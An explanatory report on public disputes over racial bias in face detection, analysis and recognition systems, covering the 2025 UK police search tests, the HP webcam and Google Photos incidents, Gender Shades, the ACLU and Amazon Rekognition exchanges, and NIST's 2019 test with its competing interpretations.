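# Public Disputes over Racial Bias in Facial Recognition and Image Systems

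## What is being argued about when an image system is called biased?

Facial recognition and image systems are programs that find faces in pictures, estimate a person's age or sex, judge whether two pictures show the same person, or generate new faces. Since about 2009, users, researchers, journalists and campaigners have accused many of them of racial bias. Some failed to detect dark-skinned faces, some mistook Black or Asian people for someone else more often than they did white people, and some drew white faces in place of faces of other races. Developers and officials have replied with measurements, apologies, technical explanations and, at times, complaints about their critics. The arguments are hard for outsiders to follow, partly because the programs do different jobs and partly because "bias" has several meanings.

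A British dispute in December 2025 began with a table of error rates. Police in the United Kingdom can search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble an unknown suspect's, and the government had commissioned a test of the search program. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, covers 3,914 searches for people who had no photograph in the test database, so any match was a mistake. At one setting, searches for white people produced a false match 0.04% of the time, searches for Asian people 4.0% and searches for Black people 5.5%. At a stricter setting, there were no false matches.

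The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that the program was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking for the commissioners who oversee local police forces in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, saw "a concerning in-built bias" and said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". A campaigner from the civil liberties group Liberty, quoted in The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), called the program a "discriminatory algorithm". Days later, the dispute turned to police conduct when Wilding and Boffey reported, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, adopted a stricter setting,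 and dropped it a month later after forces complained of getting fewer leads. All these parties accepted the laboratory's figures but disagreed about how to describe them and whom to blame.

### Detection, analysis, recognition and generation

Face detection means determining whether a picture contains a face and where it is. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) describes a method from 2001 that is still widely used. The program slides simple rectangular patterns across the picture and checks for typical changes in brightness, such as the edge between the eyes and the forehead. When a detector misses a face, the device behaves as if nobody were there.

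Face analysis starts from a face and estimates something about it, such as sex, age or whether the person is smiling, without identifying anyone.

Face recognition compares faces. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a phone or passport gate checks a new picture against a single stored one. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, a program searches a database for the person in a picture, as the British police program does. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report on a large test at the US standards agency NIST, stress that recognition works differently from analysis. An analysis program that classifies faces has built-in categories, such as male and female or happy and sad, and needs only one picture. A recognition program has no built-in list of people. It turns each picture into a string of numbers related to identity, then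 measures how similar two strings are, usually for people who were not in its training data.

Image generation produces a new picture from a written request or from a blurred or partial image. There is often no single right answer to count errors against, so complaints concern which faces a program tends to draw.

A result about one of these tasks is weak evidence about another, but people often treat it as good evidence. Grother and colleagues complained that critics had widely cited two studies as proof that face recognition was inaccurate. Neither study had tested face recognition. Both had tested programs that classify faces by sex, and found that they did poorly on Black women. Even within face analysis, results do not transfer reliably from one task to another. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested commercial programs on pictures of 80 celebrities in October 2019.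 For Microsoft and Amazon, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was half a percentage point or less when the programs classified sex, but about 29 points when they estimated age.

In the British case, the newspaper Morning Star described the program at issue as one that checks live footage of passers-by, but the laboratory had tested database searches that use still photographs after an event. The same confusion can favour the police. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the live cameras of London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. That figure doesn't show that the database search is accurate, because the search runs on different software. The rate is also a share of all the faces that the cameras scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was about 0.5%, or ten out of 2,077.

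### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A facial recognition program produces a similarity score for two pictures, and the operator sets a match threshold, the lowest score at which the program reports a match. A false positive occurs when pictures of two different people reach the threshold, and a false negative occurs when two pictures of the same person fall below it.

Suppose an examiner tests a program on Group A and Group B, using the same threshold for both. For each group, the examiner gives the program 1,000 pairs of pictures showing different people and 1,000 pairs in which both pictures show the same person.

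| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives at threshold 0.80 | 2 (0.2%) | 20 (2%) |
| False negatives at threshold 0.80 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| False positives at threshold 0.90 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| False negatives at threshold 0.90 | 80 (8%) | 120 (12%) |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program confuses members of Group B ten times as often, although the same threshold applies to everybody. This happens because the program tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from Group B, so more of those pairs pass the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes nearly all the false positives but causes many more missed matches, which now fall more heavily on Group B. Since most real systems run at one fixed threshold, Grother and colleagues argue that anyone reporting on bias should give both error rates for each group at that threshold, which they found authors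 rarely do.

The British figures follow much the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.80, the program found 99.0% of the people who were in the database and gave a false match in 2.7% of searches for people who were not. At 0.90, it gave no false matches but found only 91.9% of the people in the database: 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. A defender can therefore quote a true figure that does not address the complaint. The trade publication Policing Insight cited the laboratory's data when it stated that the program returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. That rate describes searches for people who are in the database. At the same setting, 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database gave a false match.

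The critics' figures also need care. Wilding and Boffey wrote that, at certain settings, the program produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The laboratory's rates at the 0.80 setting were 9.9% and 0.1%, but the multiple of 100 is imprecise because the margin of error on the 0.1% was about as large as the figure itself. It is well established that Black people faced more false matches than white people, since chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand.

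The threshold had practical consequences for police searches. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the stricter setting cut the share of searches that gave a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong and some right, but the percentages do not show how many of each. Outsiders also cannot compare settings between systems, because each developer has its own scale and a score of 0.8 on one program may mean something quite different on another.

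Searching a database creates more chances for a false match than comparing two photographs. If each comparison of two different people has a chance *p* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* photographs gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that probability is about 16% for a database of 180,000 photographs and nearly 100% for one of 19 million. This is only a rough guide, because some developers have built programs whose false match rate hardly grows with the size of the database.

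Investigators sometimes use no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, whether or not the right person is among them. Every search for someone who is not in the database yields false candidates, and Grother and colleagues note that what matters is how well a human reviewer sorts them. The Home Office rested much of its defence on this review, saying that a trained operator and an investigator look at every possible match before anyone acts. The police inspectorate later found the safeguard uneven. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that the results were leads, not evidence, and the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The person at risk in such a search is usually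 someone else whose old custody photograph resembles the suspect.

### What "bias" can mean

To a statistician, a sample is biased if it differs systematically from the population it represents. A collection of face photographs that shows mostly white men is skewed in this sense, regardless of who assembled it or why. "Dataset bias" generally means this kind of skew in the training data. Leslie writes that until shortly before 2020 nearly all the large face datasets had too many white men and too few women and people of colour, and that programs become less accurate for the groups that appear least in their training data. He traces the pattern back to photographic film, whose makers long tuned its chemistry to light skin. Skewed data is one possible cause of unequal errors, along with lighting, cameras and the learning method, and a table of error rates cannot show which of these are responsible.

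Machine learning researchers also use the word "bias" for the assumptions that every learning method must add, because examples alone never determine what a program should do with a new case. They call these assumptions the method's inductive bias. Someone who draws a straight line through a few points has assumed that the points in between lie on the line. The neural networks common in face recognition pass small filters over the whole picture, which amounts to assuming that an edge or an eye is worth looking for wherever it appears. The term doesn't imply prejudice, but an assumption of this kind can still affect racial groups differently. Researchers argued over this possibility in 2020 after the program PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face.

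Most official tests measure unequal error rates, under the name "demographic differential". Grother and colleagues distinguish differences in scores from differences in outcomes. If one group's scores are higher but none reaches the threshold, no one is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory likewise counts a system as equitable if the groups fare alike, if the differences could be due to chance, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. By that standard, the police program was equitable in its false matches at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.80, so whether it was biased depended on the threshold.

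Campaigners who call an image system biased often mean that it is socially unjust. That includes its error rates, but also who uses it, on whom and with what consequences. Two objections would remain even if error rates were equal. Raji and colleagues argue that sorting faces into male and female can harm transgender people even when the program is right. Leslie asks whether anyone should build these systems at all, given their use in surveillance, but also reports defenders' argument that they help to find missing children and criminal suspects.

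The laboratory's own calculations show how much the error pattern depends on how the system is used. With equal numbers of searches for each group, and a looser threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the scientists reweighted the searches to match police arrest numbers, the shares became 9% and 29%. They concluded that who is searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. After reweighting, Black men and women together still made up a quarter of the wrong candidates, compared with 4% of the population of England and Wales. However, the test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike a real one. An engineer could attribute that quarter largely to the pattern of arrests, which a campaigner could say is itself the injustice.

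### One finding in two wordings

Communication scholars call this kind of selection framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as picking out some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A frame may do all four or only some. His best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In it, 72% of participants chose a programme over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 people die.

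The invented example above can be described neutrally: "At a threshold of 0.80, the program falsely matched 2 in 1,000 pairs of different people from Group A and 20 in 1,000 from Group B." A critic might write: "The program is ten times as likely to mistake innocent members of Group B for someone else because its makers neglected them. That is discrimination, and the police must stop using the program." A defender might write: "The program is right 99% of the time, and its few errors come from a low setting that engineers can simply adjust. It would be irresponsible to give up a tool that catches offenders."

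Both writers have the arithmetic right. At that threshold, 42 of the 4,000 comparisons were wrong, about 1%, and the false positive rates differ tenfold. But each leaves out the other's number, and Entman holds that such omissions can guide an audience as much as what a text includes. The rest of each sentence goes beyond the data. The table contains nothing about neglect by the makers, and it does not support the defender's easy remedy, since the higher threshold leaves Group B with more missed matches.

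The real exchange of December 2025 was milder, but the two sides differed in a similar way. The phrase "in a limited set of circumstances" locates the problem in the settings, where an operator can avoid it, while "in-built bias" locates it in the program and raises the question of who approved it. Entman adds that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to affect its readers, and that people choose frames consciously or unconsciously. A slanted sentence about error rates is therefore poor evidence of its author's motives.

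## How did the first public accusations arise, and how did companies answer them?

One of the earliest public accusations came in a home-made video in December 2009. Two co-workers, apparently in an electronics shop, tried out the webcam of a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer, which HP had designed to pan and zoom to keep a user's face in the picture. The webcam followed Wanda Zamen, who is white, but did not move for Desi Cryer, who is Black. "I think my blackness is interfering with the computer's ability to follow me," Cryer said, according to HotHardware's *Racist HP Computers Lampooned By Store Employees*. He added that "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist" and that he had bought one for Christmas. The trade site Silicon UK noted that he seemed to be joking. The video drew more than 400,000 views, according to a CNN report that forum user Thomas Veil reposted in *HP webcam can't see black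 people*.

HP answered on 21 December, eleven days after the video went up (Ferguson, 2009, *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software*). Tony Welch, a social media strategist in HP's computer division, thanked the pair, linked to their video and promised to look into the fault. HP also gave a technical explanation, printed in full in *HP Face-Tracker Software Can't See Black People* (Hing, 2009). HP said the software used "standard algorithms" that measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have difficulty detecting that contrast when there was too little light in front of the user.

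The camera worked for Zamen but not for Cryer when they took turns in front of it in the same light, so HP's lighting explanation, though plausible, does not answer the complaint. Hing told HP to keep working on the problem because its customers included people of colour.

A Computerworld columnist called HP's answer "darn near perfect" as public relations because Welch had stayed friendly, thanked his critics and not become defensive. Press reports from that month describe an investigation, but it is unclear whether HP ever repaired the software.

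Google faced a more serious complaint in June 2015, a month after it launched Google Photos, which sorts pictures into folders by what they show. Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found that the service had put pictures of himself and a friend, both Black, in a folder labelled "gorillas". The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021) puts the number of mislabelled photographs at 80. Alciné complained on Twitter, and about two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, asked permission to examine his account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Zunger called the label "100% Not OK" and thanked Alciné for helping to fix it. A spokesperson told reporters that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", the consumer technology site Techlicious reported.

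Google admitted the fault at once but had trouble fixing it. After the first attempt, Alciné reported that two photographs still came up under the word, in an exchange reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. Google then stopped giving any photograph the label, and Zunger promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites a Wired finding that Google withheld the label even from pictures of real gorillas. Wired published that finding in January 2018, so the block lasted at least two and a half years.

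Blocking the label eliminated every false positive, but it also meant the program missed every gorilla. Google had a good reason to accept this, because comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, while failing to label a gorilla harms nobody. But the block doesn't show that the program got better at recognising dark-skinned people, an improvement Zunger had promised.

### Gender Shades puts numbers on the complaint

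A video or screenshot can prove that a failure happens, but not how often or to whom. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, set out to measure this. In testimony to the US Congress, Buolamwini (2019) said she had "personally experienced erasure and bias from machines" that analyse faces.

The existing test collections were little help in detecting racial bias because most of the people in them had lighter skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the government's collection, or 22 people out of 500, so a program could fail on most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

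They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. They sorted the portraits by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people within one category vary widely in appearance. A test on light-skinned Black Americans, for example, could miss a fault that affects darker-skinned ones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. A dermatologist made the final decision on each portrait.

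In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
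| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company might advertise the figures in the right-hand column, but they hide how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the sample but accounted for more than 60% of each program's mistakes. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

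Nearly all the lighter-skinned people were European and nearly all the darker-skinned people were African. The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with less variation in pose, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good and consistent quality and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

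This check deals with most of the objection, although it leaves only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison. It doesn't identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data. They could not test this because none of the companies' documentation described that data.

The authors had sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM was the quickest to release a new version and the most forthcoming. Its representative told MIT News that Buolamwini was "bringing up some very important points" and that a new model, trained on half a million images, was much more balanced. He said IBM had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the study. By April 2019, according to Insurance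 Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM described "a very fruitful relationship" with her, while Microsoft declined to comment and Megvii did not immediately reply.

When IBM conceded the problem, it also reported that its new program misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women on its own version of the test. Outside researchers tested the program in August 2018 and found an error rate of 16.97% for the same group. The main known difference between the tests is that IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. To make its training data more diverse, IBM also built a collection of a million faces from photographs on the sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to that use.

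### The ACLU searches for members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, wanted police to stop using Amazon's Rekognition altogether, whereas HP's and Google's critics had wanted those companies' products to work properly for everyone. Rekognition is a program that can analyse and match faces, and Amazon sold it to businesses and at least one police force.

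Snow (2018), a lawyer at the ACLU's Northern California branch, described the organisation's test of Amazon's Rekognition in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the program, searched them for every member of the House and Senate, and left the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The program matched 28 members to photographs of other people. The test cost $12.33. Snow wrote that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. He called on Congress to suspend police use of face recognition.

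The 28 false matches affected about one member in 19. Since the program compared 535 people with 25,000 photographs, that is roughly two errors per million comparisons. Non-white members accounted for 39% of the false matches, which Gizmodo, a technology news site, misreported as their error rate. Snow's percentages imply that about one in ten members of colour got a false match, compared with about one in 25 of the others. These rates are rough because there were so few cases, though chance alone would produce so wide a gap only once or twice in a hundred tests.

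The test can't show whether the program caused the gap. Snow did not give the racial make-up of the arrest photographs. If people of colour were over-represented among them, members of colour would have had more lookalikes there, and so more false matches, even if the program treated every pair of faces alike. An engineer would need to know the cause to decide what to repair, though it makes little difference to someone facing a false accusation.

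### Amazon's objection about the threshold

Amazon disputed the method. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quoted a spokesperson who said on the day of the report that an 80% confidence threshold was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs or animals but not for identifying individuals, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, who managed Amazon's machine learning services, recommended 99%. The technology news site GeekWire reported his claim that Amazon had repeated the test at that setting against 850,000 faces and found no false matches. Wood compared rejecting the technology because someone might use the wrong setting to deciding to "throw away the oven" because the wrong temperature could burn a pizza.

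The ACLU replied to both statements. After the first, it pointed out that Amazon set the 80% default itself, did not ask customers how they were using the program, and showed an 80% setting on its own website in an example of identity verification. After the second, ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* added that in June 2017 Amazon and a sheriff's office in Oregon had jointly published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%. Snow said that Amazon was still in denial.

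Amazon was right on the narrow technical point that the ACLU's count doesn't show how the program performs at the 99% setting. The difference may be very large. If false matches had continued at the ACLU's rate, searching 850,000 faces at the 80% setting would have produced a false match for more than four in five members of Congress, while Amazon reported none at 99%. But finding no false matches in 535 searches is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 180, and Amazon gave no figure for missed matches.

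The objection did not settle the matter, because the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was not using the 99% setting. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson told Gizmodo in January 2019. The program gave deputies the five most similar faces for each search, however low the scores, and Business Insider, citing The Washington Post, reported that it did not show them the scores. A police force might avoid a strict setting because it can hide correct matches. One of the office's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden.

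The sheriff's office said it treated the results as leads and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the program. Amazon told Gizmodo that a police force that ignored its advice to use a 99% threshold was not using Rekognition irresponsibly. That position is reasonable if human review is the real safeguard, but then Amazon cannot also use the threshold as its main answer to the ACLU. *About-Face*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accused Amazon of recommending high thresholds in public while privately encouraging police to use lower ones, and noted that Amazon had helped the Oregon office design its system.

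Accuracy was only part of the ACLU's complaint. The group also feared that police would use the program to follow protesters and immigrants, and it argued that changing the threshold would not reduce this danger and might increase it. Within a day, five of the 28 members wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, some to demand a meeting and others to ask about sales to police. Wood conceded to them that it was "a very reasonable idea" for the government to specify what confidence levels police should use.

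### A second audit and a second Amazon reply

Meanwhile, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, were studying whether naming companies in public helps. In August 2018 they ran the parliamentary portraits through new versions of the three programs from Gender Shades. They also tested two programs the first study had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

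Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies named in the first study had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from about 21 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM. Overall accuracy also improved, so the companies had not narrowed the gaps by making their programs worse for other groups. Kairos and Amazon, which the first study had not included, did about as badly as the first three companies had in 2017. Kairos's program misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women and Amazon's 31.4%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

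This evidence, along with the speed of the changes, suggests but does not prove that publicity works. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. IBM had begun its new model before it saw the results. The companies may also have tuned their programs to this kind of picture. They did not have the first study's collection, but the study had explained how to rebuild it. Kairos's program still did poorly, even though the company's founder had responded to Gender Shades with concern and described the issue as personal to him as a minority founder.

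Amazon responded within a day of the press coverage in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood called the study misleading and its conclusions false. He made several objections of varying strength.

His main objection was that face analysis is not face recognition. He wrote that the two features use different technology and training data, so nobody should judge one by testing the other. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed, complaining in *Note to Press* (2019) that almost all the news coverage had confused two things "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". The distinction is sound, and Grother and colleagues at NIST later made the same complaint about how people cited such studies. Raji and Buolamwini had invited the criticism by writing that they meant to expose weaknesses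 in "commercial facial recognition products".

Part of this dispute was about terminology. Gender Shades used "facial analysis" to cover detection, classification and recognition, whereas Amazon used it for one feature and "facial recognition" for another. The test measured how well Rekognition labels faces as male or female, so Amazon was right to object that it does not show Rekognition must misidentify Black women in police searches. But Amazon sold that labeling feature, and it was wrong about nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in the test.

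Wood also objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. He recommended a 99% threshold for police matching faces but gave no equivalent figure for classifying sex. He then reported that Amazon had compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99%. Wood had accused the researchers of substituting recognition for analysis or the reverse, but he answered their finding about analysis with a test of recognition.

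Wood's point about versions was fairer. The researchers had tested Rekognition in August 2018, and Amazon had made what he called significant improvements in November. Customers were using the tested version in August, so the finding was true when the researchers made it, but newspaper readers in January could easily have thought it described the current product. The later test of celebrity photographs by Raji, Gebru and colleagues partly supports Wood, since by October 2019 Rekognition showed almost no gap between groups in classifying sex. The test does not show whether the November update, the publicity or the different photographs explain the better result.

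Wood's most relevant evidence was Amazon's own test of the new version on 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, and its sample was much larger than the parliamentary one. But Amazon sorted people by ethnicity, while Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen skin type because an ethnic category can contain many skin tones. A program could do well on African Americans on average and still do badly on those with the darkest skin. Outsiders also could not easily check the result. Wood said that Amazon welcomed work with NIST, but that Rekognition was too large and too dependent on Amazon's computers for anyone to download and test it elsewhere.

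Both sides also complained about each other's conduct. Wood wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate, and he accused critics of amplifying "false and misleading conclusions through the news media". Buolamwini (2019) replied on 28 January in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, attributing the criticisms to "those with interest" in the matter. On the central objection, she argued that a company which sells one biased product for analysing faces is unlikely to have others that are completely unbiased. That is a good reason to test the other products, but it doesn't show that they are biased. She also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Internet Health Report, that both accurate and inaccurate uses of the technology could violate civil liberties.

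### The researchers' letter

In late March 2019, a group of artificial intelligence researchers sided with Buolamwini and Raji in an open letter. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported 26 signatories, and POGO later counted more than 70. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud computing division. Others worked at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, some of which competed with Amazon.

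The signatories called the response of Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of public policy, "disappointing", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. Amazon had appealed to its recommended settings, and the signatories answered that researchers should test such programs "in the real world, in ways that it is likely to be used". The Oregon sheriff's office had already shown that actual use could differ widely from those settings. The letter also addressed the defence that a human makes the final decision. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quotes its warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer more than it deserves. If officers have this bias, human review will catch fewer false matches than Amazon supposed, although the Oregon case provided no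 figures on how many it caught.

The letter ended by calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The signatories wrote that there were no laws or required standards to ensure that police use of it respected civil liberties. The audit's error rate in classifying the sex of parliamentarians could not justify this demand alone. The demand also depended on the lack of regulation, how police were using the program, and a judgement about who should bear the risk while these questions remained open. Amazon did not pause sales of Rekognition to police until June 2020.

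## Why have official tests not ended the argument?

Amazon had objected that its critics tested the wrong feature at the wrong setting, and outsiders could not easily check the tests Amazon ran in reply. NIST, the US standards agency, was in a better position to measure the problem because it sells no facial recognition program, can use government photographs, and receives programs from developers to test. Using 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people, Grother and colleagues at NIST reported in December 2019 how 189 programs from 99 developers performed on people of different races, sexes and ages. Within weeks, a British newspaper used the words "racist and sexist" in a headline about the results, while an American think tank cited the same results to argue that the best programs were neither racist nor sexist.

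### What NIST found

The pictures came from four US government collections: mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The border pictures were of lower quality because officers had little time and could not control the surroundings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth, and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to race.

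False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. On the arrest photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and Black and Asian Americans also had raised rates. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the racial one. Children and elderly people had more than middle-aged people.

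Some programs developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests, but does not prove, that training data matters, since programs can evidently tell East Asian faces apart.

False negative rates by group varied with the set of photographs, so they do not support the simple claim that face recognition fails on Black people. Black and white Americans had the lowest rates of any group on arrest photographs, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest on border photographs. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, because police use equipment set up to take good pictures of people of all races and border officers do not.

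The harm from an error also depends on what the program is for. At a passport gate, a traveller the program fails to recognise can usually try again, while a false positive lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. In a search for people who apply for visas under several names, a false negative helps the fraudster. A higher error rate for one group therefore does not always disadvantage its members.

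### "Racist and sexist" or "neither racist nor sexist"

On 20 December 2019, the Telegraph ran the headline "'Racist and Sexist' Facial Recognition Cameras Could Lead to False Arrests". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that had sided with Amazon earlier that year, cited it as an example of misleading coverage. Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro argued in ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* that the best programs are "neither racist nor sexist".

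Both sides could draw on NIST's results because the 189 programs varied so much in quality that a claim could be true of most of them but not of the best. NIST tests whatever developers submit, including small research groups' programs that have never been used outside the laboratory. According to McLaughlin and Castro, the worst programs failed to match as many as 99% of the pairs of pictures that showed the same person, while the best failed on fewer than 1% for both Black women and white men. Grother and colleagues found differences between groups in most programs, but they detected no difference in false positives in some developers' highly accurate identification programs.

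The Telegraph's headline is partly right about the majority. NIST had tested matching programs rather than cameras, using stored photographs, and it had measured error rates, not anyone's attitude to race. The warning about false arrests was reasonable, because Grother and colleagues had listed false accusation and detention among the possible results of a false positive. American police have since arrested innocent people after false matches.

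ITIF's headline overstates its evidence. NIST had called the differences undetectable in some highly accurate programs, but ITIF said this of the most accurate programs as a group. McLaughlin and Castro looked at ten of the twenty most accurate identification programs. At least six of the ten had higher false positive rates for Black men than for white men at one threshold and lower rates at another, so the difference was detectable, though it was not a consistent bias against Black men.

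For verification, McLaughlin and Castro examined 17 of the most accurate programs and led with false negatives, where NIST had found the smaller gaps. Their figures for false positives are less reassuring. When NIST set the threshold so that a program falsely matched white men once in 10,000 comparisons, more than half of the 17 falsely matched Black men, Asian men and white women no more than three times in 10,000. This comparison therefore counts a program favourably even if it falsely matches Black men three times as often as white men, and the remaining programs did worse for at least one of these groups. It also omits Black women and Asian women. McLaughlin and Castro report results for them at a stricter threshold, but only from "several" programs, whose false positive rates were up to three times those for white men. The best programs made far fewer mistakes than typical ones and had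 much smaller gaps, but many still had gaps.

### Large ratios and small numbers

McLaughlin and Castro made a stronger argument when they distinguished relative differences (one rate divided by another) from absolute differences (one rate minus another). When errors are rare, a large relative difference may be a small problem. They cite a verification program from the company Camvi whose false positive rate was 13 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, but the higher rate was still barely more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

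Whether the problem is small depends on how many comparisons the system makes. A passport gate compares each traveller with one photograph, so a rate of one false match in 10,000 impostor attempts produces few errors. ITIF also discusses a San Diego police database that held 1.8 million photographs. At that rate, a single search of it would produce about 180 false matches, or about 14 if the rate were 13 times lower. The police would need a much stricter threshold for such a search, and might need a different program.

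ITIF estimated how many errors one of the best identification programs would make in San Diego, where police made 25,102 searches in 2018. It assumed that half the people searched for were not in the database, and that the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for those people. The program would then give 13 false positives in the year and miss 33 correct matches. The estimate also assumes pictures as good as NIST's and gives no breakdown by race, but it shows that a good program can make few errors in total, which a ratio of error rates between groups cannot show.

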